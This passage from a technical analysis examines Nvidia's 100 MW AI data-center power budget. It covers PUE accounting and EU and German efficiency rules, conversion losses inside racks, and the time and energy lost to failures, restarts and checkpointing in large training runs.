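Results vary a lot within each company. Amazon's data centers average 1.14 worldwide, but AWS's *United Kingdom Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 1.23 for London, close to Nvidia's figure despite the mild weather. Microsoft averages 1.16 in the Americas and 1.28 in Asia Pacific. Google's two sites in Singapore run at 1.12 and 1.14, so heat alone doesn't explain the differences.

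### Why PUE can mislead

The companies' averages leave out many of their newest buildings. Google includes a site only once it has reached stable operation, and Microsoft includes only data centers that it fully owns and controls and that have run for twelve months. Much AI equipment has gone into buildings that these rules exclude, and new buildings tend to have a higher PUE at first. In early 2026, Google's campuses in Mesa, Arizona, and London had quarterly PUEs of 1.22 and 1.26, and both had been reporting for less than a year. Summer heat can't explain those figures so early in the year.

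A more likely reason is that the buildings were partly empty. Suppose a data center is designed for 100 MW of computers with 10 MW of overhead, a PUE of 1.10. Half of the overhead is constant, and the other half is proportional to the computers' load. When only 30 MW of computers are running, the overhead is 6.5 MW and the PUE is 1.22, even though everything works as designed. Microsoft expects its own averages to improve as its data centers fill up.

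Nvidia's PUE of 1.1 for Vera Rubin is a design value, and Nvidia tells builders in its guidance to set a PUE target for operation at 45°C. Whether a site meets the target depends on its weather, how much of its capacity is in use and how cautiously the operator runs the cooling. Nvidia says Blackwell systems operate at "around" 1.25, which sounds more like a figure from operating experience, but it doesn't name any sites or say what period the figure covers.

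PUE also depends on where an operator draws the boundary of the site. Google said in *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, an older page from when its average PUE was 1.10, that its best site could claim less than 1.06 under a looser interpretation common in the industry. At 1.06 the overhead would be under 6%. Two companies' figures can therefore differ partly because of their accounting. Donnellan and colleagues recommend using PUE to follow one site over time or watch trends in large samples, rather than to rank a few different sites.

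Fans inside servers also distort PUE. They do the same job as the building's fans, but they draw their power after the IT meter, so their power counts as useful in PUE. In a hall where the IT equipment draws 100 kW, including 10 kW for server fans, and the building adds 25 kW, the PUE is 1.25. If liquid cooling cuts the server fans to 1 kW and the building's overhead stays the same, the hall does the same computing with 7% less power (116 kW instead of 125 kW), but its PUE worsens to 1.27.

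PUE doesn't cover water either, even though evaporating water can replace much of a compressor's work. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* (2026) gives Amazon's use in 2025 as 0.12 liters for each kilowatt-hour of computing and Google's as 1.15 liters. Google has the lower PUE, which may be partly due to its higher water use. But Meta reports an even lower PUE with only 0.19 liters, so a low PUE doesn't require heavy water use. Companies also count water differently, some by what they take from the supply and others by what they lose to evaporation.

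### The hottest hour

An operator with a fixed grid connection has to plan for the hottest afternoon of the year rather than the annual average, because the connection must supply both the computers and the cooling at that moment. If their combined demand exceeds the limit even briefly, the operator has to slow the computers down.

Google reported a PUE of 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third at its campus in Storey County, in the Nevada desert. The average for the year was 1.14. At a PUE of 1.09, a 100 MW connection could supply 92 MW of computers. Running them in the third quarter would take 112 MW, so the operator could install only 82 MW, close to the 80 MW in Nvidia's budget. The quarterly figure also averages hot afternoons with cool nights, so the PUE in the worst hour is probably higher than 1.22.

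Google's Dublin campus had a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.08 in all four quarters. Reserving 20 MW for cooling and power delivery there would leave more than half of that reserve unused for most or all of the year.

Nvidia's 20% can therefore be a sensible amount of power to set aside in a hot place, even if the overhead averages only 12% over the year. The planning terms in the August post support this reading, and Nvidia also says there that a site with suitable wiring and controls could use the spare cooling power for more computing in cooler weather. But if the 20% comes from the PUE of 1.25 that Nvidia gave in March, it may be an average over time, and the site would then need to set aside more than 20 MW for its hottest hour. TechRadar reports that cooling and power delivery use up 20% of the electricity, which makes sense only as an average, and that average would be too high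 for a large new site run by one of the big owners.

Water can narrow the gap between the average and the peak. According to TechRadar, Amazon cools with air 90% of the time and saves water for when it needs it most. But many data centers may need water on the same hot days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimates that if US data centers keep using water as intensively as in 2024, they could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity from public water systems through 2030. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. Where the local system can't deliver enough on the hottest days, operators may have to use dry cooling, which takes more electricity just when the grid is under most strain. A site with an excellent annual PUE could then need a large power reserve for a few weeks of summer.

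### EU and German rules

Outsiders will soon be able to look up the PUE of many individual sites in Europe. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power have to report their energy and water figures to a European database by 15 May each year, generally for the previous calendar year. About 770 facilities have to report, according to IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026).

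On 21 September 2026 the European Commission proposed putting these figures on public labels. As National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains, each label would grade a site's PUE from A (1.15 or less) to G (above 1.9). A document accompanying the labels would explain how climate affects PUE. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have two months to scrutinize the proposal before it can take effect. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) gives 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels.

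The labels wouldn't force anyone to improve, but the Commission is separately developing binding minimum standards. It is taking comments on them until 14 December 2026 and expects to adopt them in the second quarter of 2027. IO+ reports that the proposal would require existing data centers to have a PUE below 1.5 by 2030, and new ones to have a PUE below 1.3 by design and below 1.4 within three years of operation. The looser operating limit allows new sites to perform worse than designed. A site with Nvidia's PUE of 1.25 would meet all three limits.

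Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, goes further. It requires data centers that opened before July 2026 to reach an annual average PUE of 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030. In the worldwide Uptime survey, Donnellan and colleagues found that 23% of respondents work in a data center averaging below 1.3. German data centers that open from July 2026 on have to reach 1.2 within two years, and IO+ says the Netherlands also requires 1.2 or less from new data centers. At a PUE of 1.2, overhead takes 16.7% of a site's energy, so a new German or Dutch site that lost Nvidia's 20% over the year would exceed the limit.

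The German limits apply to the annual average, so a site can comply and still need far more cooling power on a hot afternoon. The EU's grades leave out everything beyond the IT meter. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticized the draft label in April for not addressing the efficiency of the IT equipment itself. Besides PUE, the label's indicators cover water, reused heat, energy sources and services to the grid. None of them would measure how much power is lost in a rack before reaching the chips, or how much the chips use to repeat work after a failure. A site with a PUE of 1.15 would get an A, but if Nvidia is right about those two losses, only 65% of its power would do AI work.

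## Measuring what is lost inside the rack

Nvidia deducts 10 MW for racks from its 100 MW budget, or 12.5% of the 80 MW that reaches them. It doesn't define this deduction in any text that gives the figure. Descriptions vary from TechRadar's misconfigured racks to Nvidia's "rack losses", and could refer to operator mistakes, unused reserve or heat from power supplies. Each explanation implies a different amount of power, so comparing those amounts with the 10 MW helps show which one fits.

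### What the 10 MW could cover

Unused reserve is a poor explanation for the power Nvidia deducts inside the rack. In tests that Nvidia published in August, MaxLPS cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 kW to 90 kW, or 28%. If the deduction were the difference between conventional planning and MaxLPS, it would be about 22 MW of the 80 MW, more than twice what Nvidia deducts.

The item also can't cover all the non-GPU equipment in the racks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centers, used Nvidia's specifications to calculate the shares for GB200 systems at peak operation. A server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, because it also contains host processors (the general-purpose chips that direct the GPUs), network links and storage. All the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times the power of the servers. GPUs therefore get 1/(1.53 × 1.14), or 57%, of the IT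 power. Out of 80 MW, that is 46 MW for the GPUs and 34 MW for everything else.

Nvidia subtracts only 10 MW at this step, so its "AI load" must include most of the power for host processors and networking. That is defensible, since GPUs can't train a model without them, but it means GPUs get less than the 60% that Nvidia counts as AI work.

By Epoch AI's ratios, the equipment outside the servers, mainly network switches and management computers, takes 12.3% of IT power, or 9.8 MW, which is close to Nvidia's 10 MW. Nvidia's budget has no line for such equipment, so the 10 MW could be the power it uses, oddly labeled. If so, the budget would include nothing for conversion losses, which occur in every rack.

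### From alternating current to one volt

Inside the rack, power supplies feed direct current at about 50 volts to the servers through a copper bar called the busbar. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes how an intermediate converter on each server tray then lowers the voltage again, and voltage regulators next to the chip bring it down to the final level.

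Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi (2026), in *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers*, add that a power supply usually has two stages. The first produces direct current at about 400 volts, and the second lowers the voltage to 48–54 volts. The intermediate converter then lowers it to 12 volts, and the regulators lower it to the 0.6–0.8 volts that today's processors use.

The regulators sit close to the chip because delivering power at low voltage requires a large current. A chip that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs 1,250 amps. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so a path with a resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm would waste 31 watts, or 3% of the chip's power. At 54 volts, the same path could deliver 1,000 watts and waste less than a hundredth of a watt. Zahner and colleagues cite projections that processors will need 2,000 amps or more by 2028.

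Each converter passes on only part of what it receives, so the efficiencies multiply. Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, calculated the result for a chain from 240 volts of alternating current to a 1-volt chip, using manufacturers' efficiency curves. Under a steady load, the conversion to 400 volts is 98.7% efficient, the step to 51 volts 98.05%, and the last step 94%:

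0.987 × 0.9805 × 0.94 = 0.910

The chip gets 91% of the power, and the other 9% becomes heat on the way. Almost two thirds of that loss occurs in the last step.

But AI chips rarely draw steady power, and converters are less efficient at light loads. Joshi and colleagues therefore modeled a load that alternates every half-second between 5,000 and 510 watts. The chain is 90.35% efficient at the higher level and 81.55% at the lower. Most of the energy flows at the higher level, so the overall efficiency is closer to the first figure. Over a one-second cycle, the rack takes in about 3,080 joules and the chips receive 2,755, which is an efficiency of 89.45%. The loss is 10.6%, compared with 9.0% for a steady load of the same average power.

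Nobody measured these values in an Nvidia rack. The curves for the first two steps come from one manufacturer's demonstration kits, which are probably better than much of the equipment in use. The calculation also leaves out the resistance of the busbar and circuit boards, and it assumes a single step from about 48 volts to 1 volt, where most current systems use two. A real rack could easily lose more. But a load that spends half its time at a tenth of full power is a severe test, and a smaller swing would add less loss.

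### Fans, pumps and warm air

Fans add to the loss in air-cooled servers. In *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar*, Patterson, Poole and colleagues (2013) compared two modeled servers of that era. The processors, memory and other working parts drew 198 watts in each. The cheaper server drew 330 watts in total, including 18 watts (5.5%) for the fans. The other, which had better fans, power supplies and regulators, drew 266 watts, including 12 watts (4.5%) for the fans.

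Fans use much more power at higher speeds. In Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, raising the speed of the large blower in each cabinet by half, from 40 to 60 hertz, roughly tripled its power, from 1.2 to 3.7 kW (Hsu, Poole and Maxwell, 2012, *The Energy Efficiency of the Jaguar Supercomputer*).

Liquid cooling removes most of this load. About a fifth of capacity in Blackwell systems is still air-cooled, and if fan power falls in proportion, fans take about 1% of the rack's power instead of 5%. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes an optional cabinet of air-cooled power supplies for Vera Rubin racks. So BGR's *NVIDIA's New Liquid-Cooled Data Centers Are Running At An Unexpected Temperature* isn't quite right to describe Vera Rubin sites as having no fans at all.

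Liquid cooling needs pumps, and their location determines how their power is counted. A pump built into the rack draws IT power, but operators would normally count the same pump with the building if it stood at the end of the row or in a plant room. Moving the pump out of the rack therefore lowers the measured rack loss without saving any electricity.

Liquid-cooled racks also leak some heat into the room. This doesn't add to the rack's own consumption, because the electricity that produced the heat was already metered. The building's air handlers have to remove that heat, and the power they use to do so belongs in Nvidia's 20 MW for the building.

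### Whether 12.5% is plausible

Adding 1% for fans to Joshi and colleagues' result for a swinging load brings the loss to 11.4%. Losing another 1.2% in the busbar and circuit boards would bring it to 12.5%. With a steady load, the busbar and boards would have to lose about 2.8% to reach the same total, which is high but possible in a rack with older converters. So 12.5% is a believable loss for a liquid-cooled rack that runs on alternating current, though the best equipment should lose less.

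| Possible meaning of the rack item | Share of IT power | Amount out of 80 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion losses, steady load | 9.0% | 7.2 MW |
| Conversion losses, swinging load | 10.6% | 8.4 MW |
| Switches and other equipment outside the servers | 12.3% | 9.8 MW |
| Nvidia's figure | 12.5% | 10 MW |
| Reserve removed by MaxLPS in Nvidia's GB200 test | 28% | 22 MW |
| Everything except GPUs | 43% | 34 MW |

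The most natural reading of "rack losses" is conversion and fans, which together come close to Nvidia's number. Nvidia may not have calculated it this way, since a rounded guess of 10% of site power would also have been close to the right answer.

### How an auditor could check it

An auditor would need to know how much power enters the rack and how much reaches the components that compute. A meter at the rack's input measures the first amount, which includes the power used by the power supplies, the fans and everything else in the cabinet.

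The second part is harder. Nvidia's power-management software collects readings from individual GPUs and from racks, but subtracting the GPU readings from the rack reading would greatly overstate the loss. On Epoch AI's ratio, about 35% of a server's power goes to parts other than GPUs, and most of those parts do useful work. The auditor would also need readings for the host processors and network chips, and would need to know whether each sensor sits before or after the final voltage regulator, where most of the conversion loss occurs.

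Small errors in these readings can greatly change the calculated loss, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose 100 kW enters a rack and 87.5 kW reaches the components, a loss of 12.5%. If the component readings are off by as much as 2%, the calculated loss could be anywhere from 10.8% to 14.3%. Nvidia gives no margin of error for the readings in its August post. An auditor would have to calibrate both sets of readings, as Meta did for its racks.

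Patterson and colleagues proposed a standard measure for this in 2013. They called it IT-power usage effectiveness (ITUE), and it does for the computers what PUE does for the building. Multiplying the two gives total-power usage effectiveness (TUE):

ITUE = energy entering the IT equipment / energy reaching the computing components

TUE = PUE × ITUE

The best method, in their view, is to measure each component directly. As a simpler start, an operator could subtract the fans' power from the output of the power supplies and count the rest as computing. But the rest includes losses in the later converters, so in the chain that Joshi and colleagues analyzed, this method would miss almost two thirds of the loss.

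The researchers tried the metric on Jaguar, using averages for January 2011. Meters showed 5,260 kW leaving the switchboards for the cabinets and their cooling units, and 4,210 kW leaving the cabinets' power supplies. They had no measurements beyond that point, so they assumed that the remaining converters were 84% efficient, based on public data about other supercomputers. That left 3,536 kW for computing and made the ITUE 1.49. The building's PUE was 1.25, so the TUE was 1.86, meaning 54% of the site's energy reached the computing components.

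Nvidia gives Blackwell the same PUE as Jaguar, 1.25. The loss it lists inside the rack is equivalent to an ITUE of 1.14, which gives a TUE of 1.43. Jaguar lost a third of its IT power to conversion and cooling, whereas Nvidia claims a loss of only an eighth. Higher efficiency and liquid cooling can explain much of that improvement, but part of it may come from counting different equipment, since Jaguar's total included the pumping units for its refrigerant.

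Even the Jaguar result was uncertain. Hsu and colleagues got 1.57 from an older breakdown of a cabinet's power and 1.50 from component efficiencies. The two methods differed more on the blowers, which one put at 343 kW and the other at 524 kW. They blamed the lack of sensors and noted that vendors often keep efficiency data secret. For JUGENE, a German supercomputer, they estimated 1.36, counting only the fans' share of its cooling.

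Neither metric caught on widely. The program for *Total Power Usage Effectiveness*, a session at the SC13 supercomputing conference in 2013, lists six institutions interested in further tests, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre. In undated notes on efficiency metrics, Sommerhalter writes that TUE still lacks industry-wide adoption. Some laboratories may use it internally, but the proposed EU labels do not include it.

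### Moving to 800-volt direct current

Nvidia plans to move to 800 volts mainly because future racks will draw more power. Lee and colleagues calculate that a rack drawing 1 MW at 48 volts would need about 20,000 amps, and a busbar for that current is extremely hard to design. At 800 volts, the same rack would need 1,250 amps.

The version now entering production does little to reduce the number of conversions. Huntington and Tu describe a separate "power rack" that takes alternating current from the building and sends 800 volts to the computer racks beside it. Those racks convert the 800 volts to 54 for existing servers. The conversion from alternating current still happens, but in a separate cabinet. If an operator counts that cabinet as part of the building, its rack loss falls and its PUE rises, even if the site's total consumption stays the same.

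Later versions remove more conversion steps. With one large converter for a whole row or hall, direct current can run straight to the racks. Lee and colleagues explain that batteries can then connect to the direct-current line, avoiding the conversions to direct current and back that a conventional backup supply needs. A solid-state transformer, which uses fast electronic switches in place of a bulky conventional transformer, could eventually turn the grid's medium-voltage supply directly into 800 volts. Inside the rack, Nvidia plans to convert 800 volts to 12 in one step beside the GPU, skipping the 54-volt stage. Zahner and colleagues report that this gains about 1% over a multistage design.

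Zahner and colleagues also repeat Nvidia's claim of an overall gain of up to 5%, so their figure isn't an independent estimate. In a report covered by Zawya in January 2026, Vertiv says most data centers have three to four conversion stages between the grid and the racks. It says higher-voltage direct current would reduce that number, but doesn't give a percentage for the energy saved. Huntington and Tu say a full study of costs, reliability and operational efficiency still needs to be done.

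The values from Joshi and colleagues suggest that the rack can account for only part of the 5%. In their example, converting alternating to direct current loses 1.3%, and skipping the 54-volt stage might save another 1%. The rest would have to come from the building's equipment, or from replacing power supplies much less efficient than theirs. Every version keeps the final regulator, which loses 6%. Engineers hope to reduce the loss in the copper between regulator and chip by mounting regulators underneath the processor, but Zahner and colleagues say heat and the height of the parts still make this difficult.

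Huntington and Tu said power racks would enter production in the third quarter of 2026 and row-level systems in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest. They expect the next generation of solid-state transformers around 2029. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* reports that more than 80 companies are building equipment to a shared specification. One 40 MW data center in Taiwan, owned by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, already runs on 800 volts, according to NAND Research, and cloud companies including CoreWeave and Oracle are designing sites for it. But alternating current remains the default for Nvidia's racks, so nearly all AI data centers operating when Evans spoke would still have had the older conversion chain.

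## Measuring what failures, restarts and checkpoints cost

Nvidia's last deduction takes 10 of the 70 MW that reach the chips, or 14.3%, for failures, restarts and checkpointing. If the 14.3% is lost time, the chips do useful work for 85.7% of the time they are available. Companies that train large models publish a figure that can be compared with this, called effective training time, which is the share of a run's elapsed time spent on computation that advances the model.

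### How one failed part stops a run

In each training step, every GPU processes its share of a batch of data, and then all the GPUs combine their results to adjust the model. None can begin the next step until the others have finished. A large model also doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, so each GPU holds only a piece of it. When one GPU fails, the rest can't continue because they need its results.

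Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and described the run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, including 47 planned for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, or one every 186 minutes on average. About 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

This run stopped every 2.78 hours, counting all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Hardware faults alone stopped it about every four hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly gives 2.78 hours as the interval between hardware failures.

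One interruption every 186 minutes across 16,384 GPUs is one per GPU every 5.8 years, so the equipment wasn't especially unreliable. But a job stops when any of its GPUs fails, so a job with twice as many GPUs stops about twice as often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes, which matches Meta's rate. Rates vary between clusters. According to *TrainMover* (2024), Meta also reported an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 GPUs, which is about six times the failure rate per GPU in the Llama 3 run.

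The operator first has to notice a failure. Wan and colleagues, who describe the system that ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) uses to keep its training runs going, report that this takes about a minute when the software gives a clear error. Finding the faulty machine then takes 2 to 15 minutes. In more than a tenth of ByteDance's incidents there is no clear error, and the job hangs, slows down or produces meaningless numbers. A hung job writes nothing to its logs, and the standard communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before timing out. Sometimes a chip returns wrong results without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible.

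The operator then has to replace the faulty machine, restart the software and load the last checkpoint before the GPUs can repeat the lost steps. Wan and colleagues say this part of the process often takes more than ten minutes on 10,000 GPUs.

A run may still be slow after training resumes. Reflection AI, which develops openly available models, describes a 22-day training run on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The median time from a failure to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, but the GPUs took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. The company estimates that the run loses about an hour in total to a typical restart. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had regained its speed.

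### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints limit the work that a failure can destroy, but in a simple system the GPUs have to pause while they save. The Young–Daly rule gives the interval that loses the least time:

best interval = √(2 × checkpoint pause × mean time between failures)

The lost share of time has three parts:

lost share = pause / interval + interval / (2 × time between failures) + recovery time / time between failures

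The first part is the time spent saving. The second is the time spent repeating work, and it includes the 2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Recovery is the time from the failure until the GPUs start repeating the lost steps. A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and solving for that interval gives the square root.

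If each checkpoint pauses work for 15 seconds, a failure occurs every 186 minutes and recovery takes ten minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 15 × 11,160) = 579 seconds, or about 9.6 minutes. Saving checkpoints then takes 2.6% of the time, repeating lost work another 2.6% and recovery 5.4%, for a total loss of 10.6%. If recovery took 17 minutes, the loss would be 14.3%, the same as Nvidia's.

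Lablup's data show how close the operators of a real cluster came to the best interval. Over 55 days, a training run on 60 machines with eight B200 GPUs each had a failure about every 56 hours. In the main phase of the run, a save took about 18 seconds, so the best interval was 45 minutes, but the operators saved every 134 minutes. By the formula, saving and repeating lost work took 2.2% of their time, when 1.3% was possible. In a later phase they saved every 82 minutes, against a best interval of 58, and still came within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum, so an operator doesn't have to hit the best interval exactly.

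The average failure on this cluster lost 0.98 hours of work, close to the 1.1 hours that the formula assumes for a 134-minute interval. But the formula also assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment, which wasn't true here because operators sometimes stopped the run on purpose just after a save, losing only a few minutes of work. Loading the data at the start of a session took 33 minutes on average, so a ten-minute recovery would have been optimistic for this cluster.

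### Lost time and lost energy

A run that loses 10.6% of its time wastes less than 10.6% of its electricity, because the chips use full power when repeating steps but less while waiting. The table uses an assumed draw of 30% of full power while the chips are saving or recovering. Percentages in its last three columns are shares of what the chips could do or use if they ran at full power all the time.

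| | Power while it lasts | Time lost | Energy wasted | Capacity left idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving checkpoints | 30% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Repeating lost steps | 100% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Recovering | 30% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Total | | 10.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

The run wastes about 5% of its energy. The rest of the loss is capacity the operator has paid for but isn't using.

The 30% is an assumption; some measurements are lower and others higher. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs ten times a second while adapting existing models to new tasks, a smaller form of training. During a save, computation largely stopped and power fell close to that of an idle GPU. In separate tests, an H100 with a model loaded and no requests to answer drew 126 watts, 18% of its rated 700. The older A100 drew 73 watts, also 18% of its rating.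 *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, similarly gives an 80% drop for an H100 that stops computing to communicate. At 18% instead of 30%, the run in the example would waste 4% of its energy.

A whole cluster's power may not fall as far. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (Ma, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a cluster of 2,336 A100s whose power fell from about 0.45 MW to below 0.3 MW during checkpoints. The cluster was still drawing up to two thirds of its earlier power, and at two thirds the example run would waste about 8%. But 0.45 MW is less than 200 watts per GPU, about half of an A100's rating, so this cluster can't have been running at full power before the checkpoints. A busy cluster would probably fall below two thirds of its earlier power.

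A waiting GPU's power draw also depends on the length of the wait. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) puts it at 60–70% of peak in the brief gaps between batches, because the chip keeps its clock speed up for the next batch. During the longer wait for a checkpoint, the draw drops to near idle.

Some operators also have a reason to keep power use high when training stops. When all the GPUs in a large run stop at once, the site's demand can fall by tens of megawatts, which Meta described as straining the limits of the grid. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a measurement at a 200 MW training site by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids. The load of one 50 MW block there changed at a rate equal to almost half the block's power in a quarter of a second. Ardestani and colleagues describe one remedy in their account of Meta's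 150 MW site, which is to run dummy computation during the gaps. This steadies the load, but the waiting chips use much more electricity than idle ones without advancing the training.

If Nvidia's 10 MW divides the same way as the loss in the example, the chips use about 4.7 MW of it without advancing a model, and the other 5.3 MW is unused capacity. TechRadar's headline, in which failures and restarts "consume" 10% of every watt used, would then overstate the electricity lost to them by a factor of two.

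### What training runs have achieved

Meta reported an effective training time of more than 90% for Llama 3. Training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes on average, even if all the time spent on checkpoints is included. Automation handled most of the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual intervention.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on its own AI chips, called TPUs, using several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that the chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats, or steps that engineers later discarded while debugging the model. Multiplying 0.934 by 0.955 gives an effective training time of 89%. This is close to Meta's figure, although hardware failures interrupted Google's run several times an hour. Repeated steps use full power,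 so they waste more energy than idling for the same time. If idle TPUs draw 30% of full power, the run wasted about 6.5% of its energy.

ByteDance has the best published result. Wan and colleagues report that a three-month run on 9,600 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, reached an effective training time of up to 97%. A one-month run for a more complicated type of model did slightly worse. The figure fell slightly late in both runs, when the engineers introduced new code for handling long texts. ByteDance also had fewer interruptions than Meta. The paper lists 175 incidents for the three-month run, or one every 12 hours. At Meta's rate, the same number of GPUs would have stopped about every five hours.

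On the much smaller cluster that Lablup studied, at least one large training session was running 96.6% of the time. Subtracting the time spent on saving checkpoints, repeated work and the 33-minute loads leaves roughly 93% for useful training.

Reflection AI's run is the most recent and went worst. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that became part of the final model. Excluding 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else raises the figure to about 83%, slightly below the 85.7% in Nvidia's budget. The run had 103 recoveries, one every 4.7 hours. The lost time averages 47 minutes per recovery, far more than the median of 9.7 minutes to the first resumed step. Repeated work accounts for some of the difference, and a few long outages probably account for much of the rest. Reflection AI mentions several power failures that took down its whole fleet.

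The 83% also leaves out the slow return to full speed after restarts. Because of the restarts, Reflection AI's average speed over the whole run was about a seventh below its steady speed. With that slowdown included, the run produced only about 72% of what it would have without interruptions. In Nvidia's budget, a loss of that size would be 20 MW instead of 10.

The table's last column converts each loss of time into megawatts by applying it to the 70 MW that reaches the chips in Nvidia's budget.

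| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Effective training time | Loss on Nvidia's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, three-month run | 9,600 | 12 hours | up to 97% | 2 MW or more |
| Lablup | 480 | 56 hours | about 93% | 5 MW |
| Reflection AI, last 3.4 days | 6,144 | not given | 92% | 5 MW |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 2.8 hours | over 90% | under 7 MW |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several times 8,960 | under 30 minutes | 89% | 8 MW |
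| Nvidia's budget | not given | not given | 85.7% | 10 MW |
| Reflection AI, whole run without other uses | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 83% | 12 MW |

Nvidia's figure is therefore within the range of real results, but near the bad end. It would be plausible for a company that is new to training at this scale or is using a new generation of chips. Experienced operators have done better since at least 2024. But companies choose which runs to write up and have little reason to publish bad ones, so the typical loss may be higher than these papers suggest.

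The companies don't all count the same things. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long training will take, counts the first start-up as lost time, along with recovery and checkpoints. Google's 93.4% is based on counting every computed step as productive, including repeated ones. None of the figures includes the time lost when a run keeps going but is held back by its slowest machine. Lablup cites a study in which such delays wasted 10.4% of GPU time, mostly because the work was unevenly divided. Nvidia's list of failures, restarts and checkpointing doesn't obviously include these delays.

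A bigger problem with Nvidia's figure is that the company deducts the same 10% at a 100 MW site and at a 1,000 MW one, although larger jobs fail more often. Meta's 150 MW site has 83,000 GPUs, so a 100 MW site might have 55,000. If they all ran one job and failed as often as the GPUs in the Llama 3 run, the job would stop every 55 minutes. With the 15-second pause and ten-minute recovery from the example, it would lose about 28% of its time. At 1,000 MW it would stop every five or six minutes, before it had recovered from the previous failure. The loss can stay at 10% only if operators of larger sites recover much faster or divide the site among many separate jobs. Google's run shows that much faster recovery is possible.

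### Sites that only run finished models

Inference needs no training checkpoints. An operator typically runs many copies of a model, each on a few GPUs or a single rack, so when one copy fails the others keep answering requests. Users whose requests were on the failed copy have to wait while another copy starts their answers over.

At the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, a copy of the model that occupied a full rack of 72 GPUs would fail about once every 29 days. If the operator took an hour to replace it, the site would lose 0.14% of its capacity. Even if each replacement took a full day, the loss would be only 3.4%. Inference may wear out hardware at a different rate from training, but the failure rate would have to be much higher for the loss to approach 14.3%.

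Reflection AI reported on failures during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training its Beam model. Copies of the model attempted tasks, and a separate group of GPUs, the trainer, used the graded attempts to improve it. About 80% of the job's machines were running inference. The company recorded 99 failures in about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs, and software resolved 89 of them without help. Only about 16% of the failures affected the trainer and forced the whole job to restart. The system could replace failed inference servers while the trainer kept running, but the attempts on those servers had to start again from the beginning. One large fault took out several racks at once, and about 7% of the attempts in a single batch were lost.

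Failures also lead inference operators to keep spare capacity, as NVIDIA mentions in its August post. These reserves can be large. For its main training job, Reflection AI used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight, or 11%, ready as replacements, though it ran less urgent work on them in the meantime.

Nvidia doesn't distinguish between training and inference sites, even though the tests it published alongside the power budget all used inference. For a site that only runs inference, the 10 MW loss looks far too high, and without it close to 70% of the power would go to AI work. At a site with the 60% share of inference that Evans expects by 2030, failures would waste about 4 MW out of every 100 if training lost the 14.3% in Nvidia's budget.

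### Shortening the interruptions

An operator can reduce the pauses and the repeated work by saving without stopping the GPUs. The GPUs copy their data to the ordinary memory of their own server or a neighboring one, then continue training while other software moves the copy to storage. In ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, a conventional save held up training for 13 seconds and the new method for 0.02 seconds. The GPUs could save after every step and lose less than 0.9% of their speed. In the example with a failure every 186 minutes, this would nearly eliminate the pauses and the repeated work, but not the 5.4% lost to recovery.

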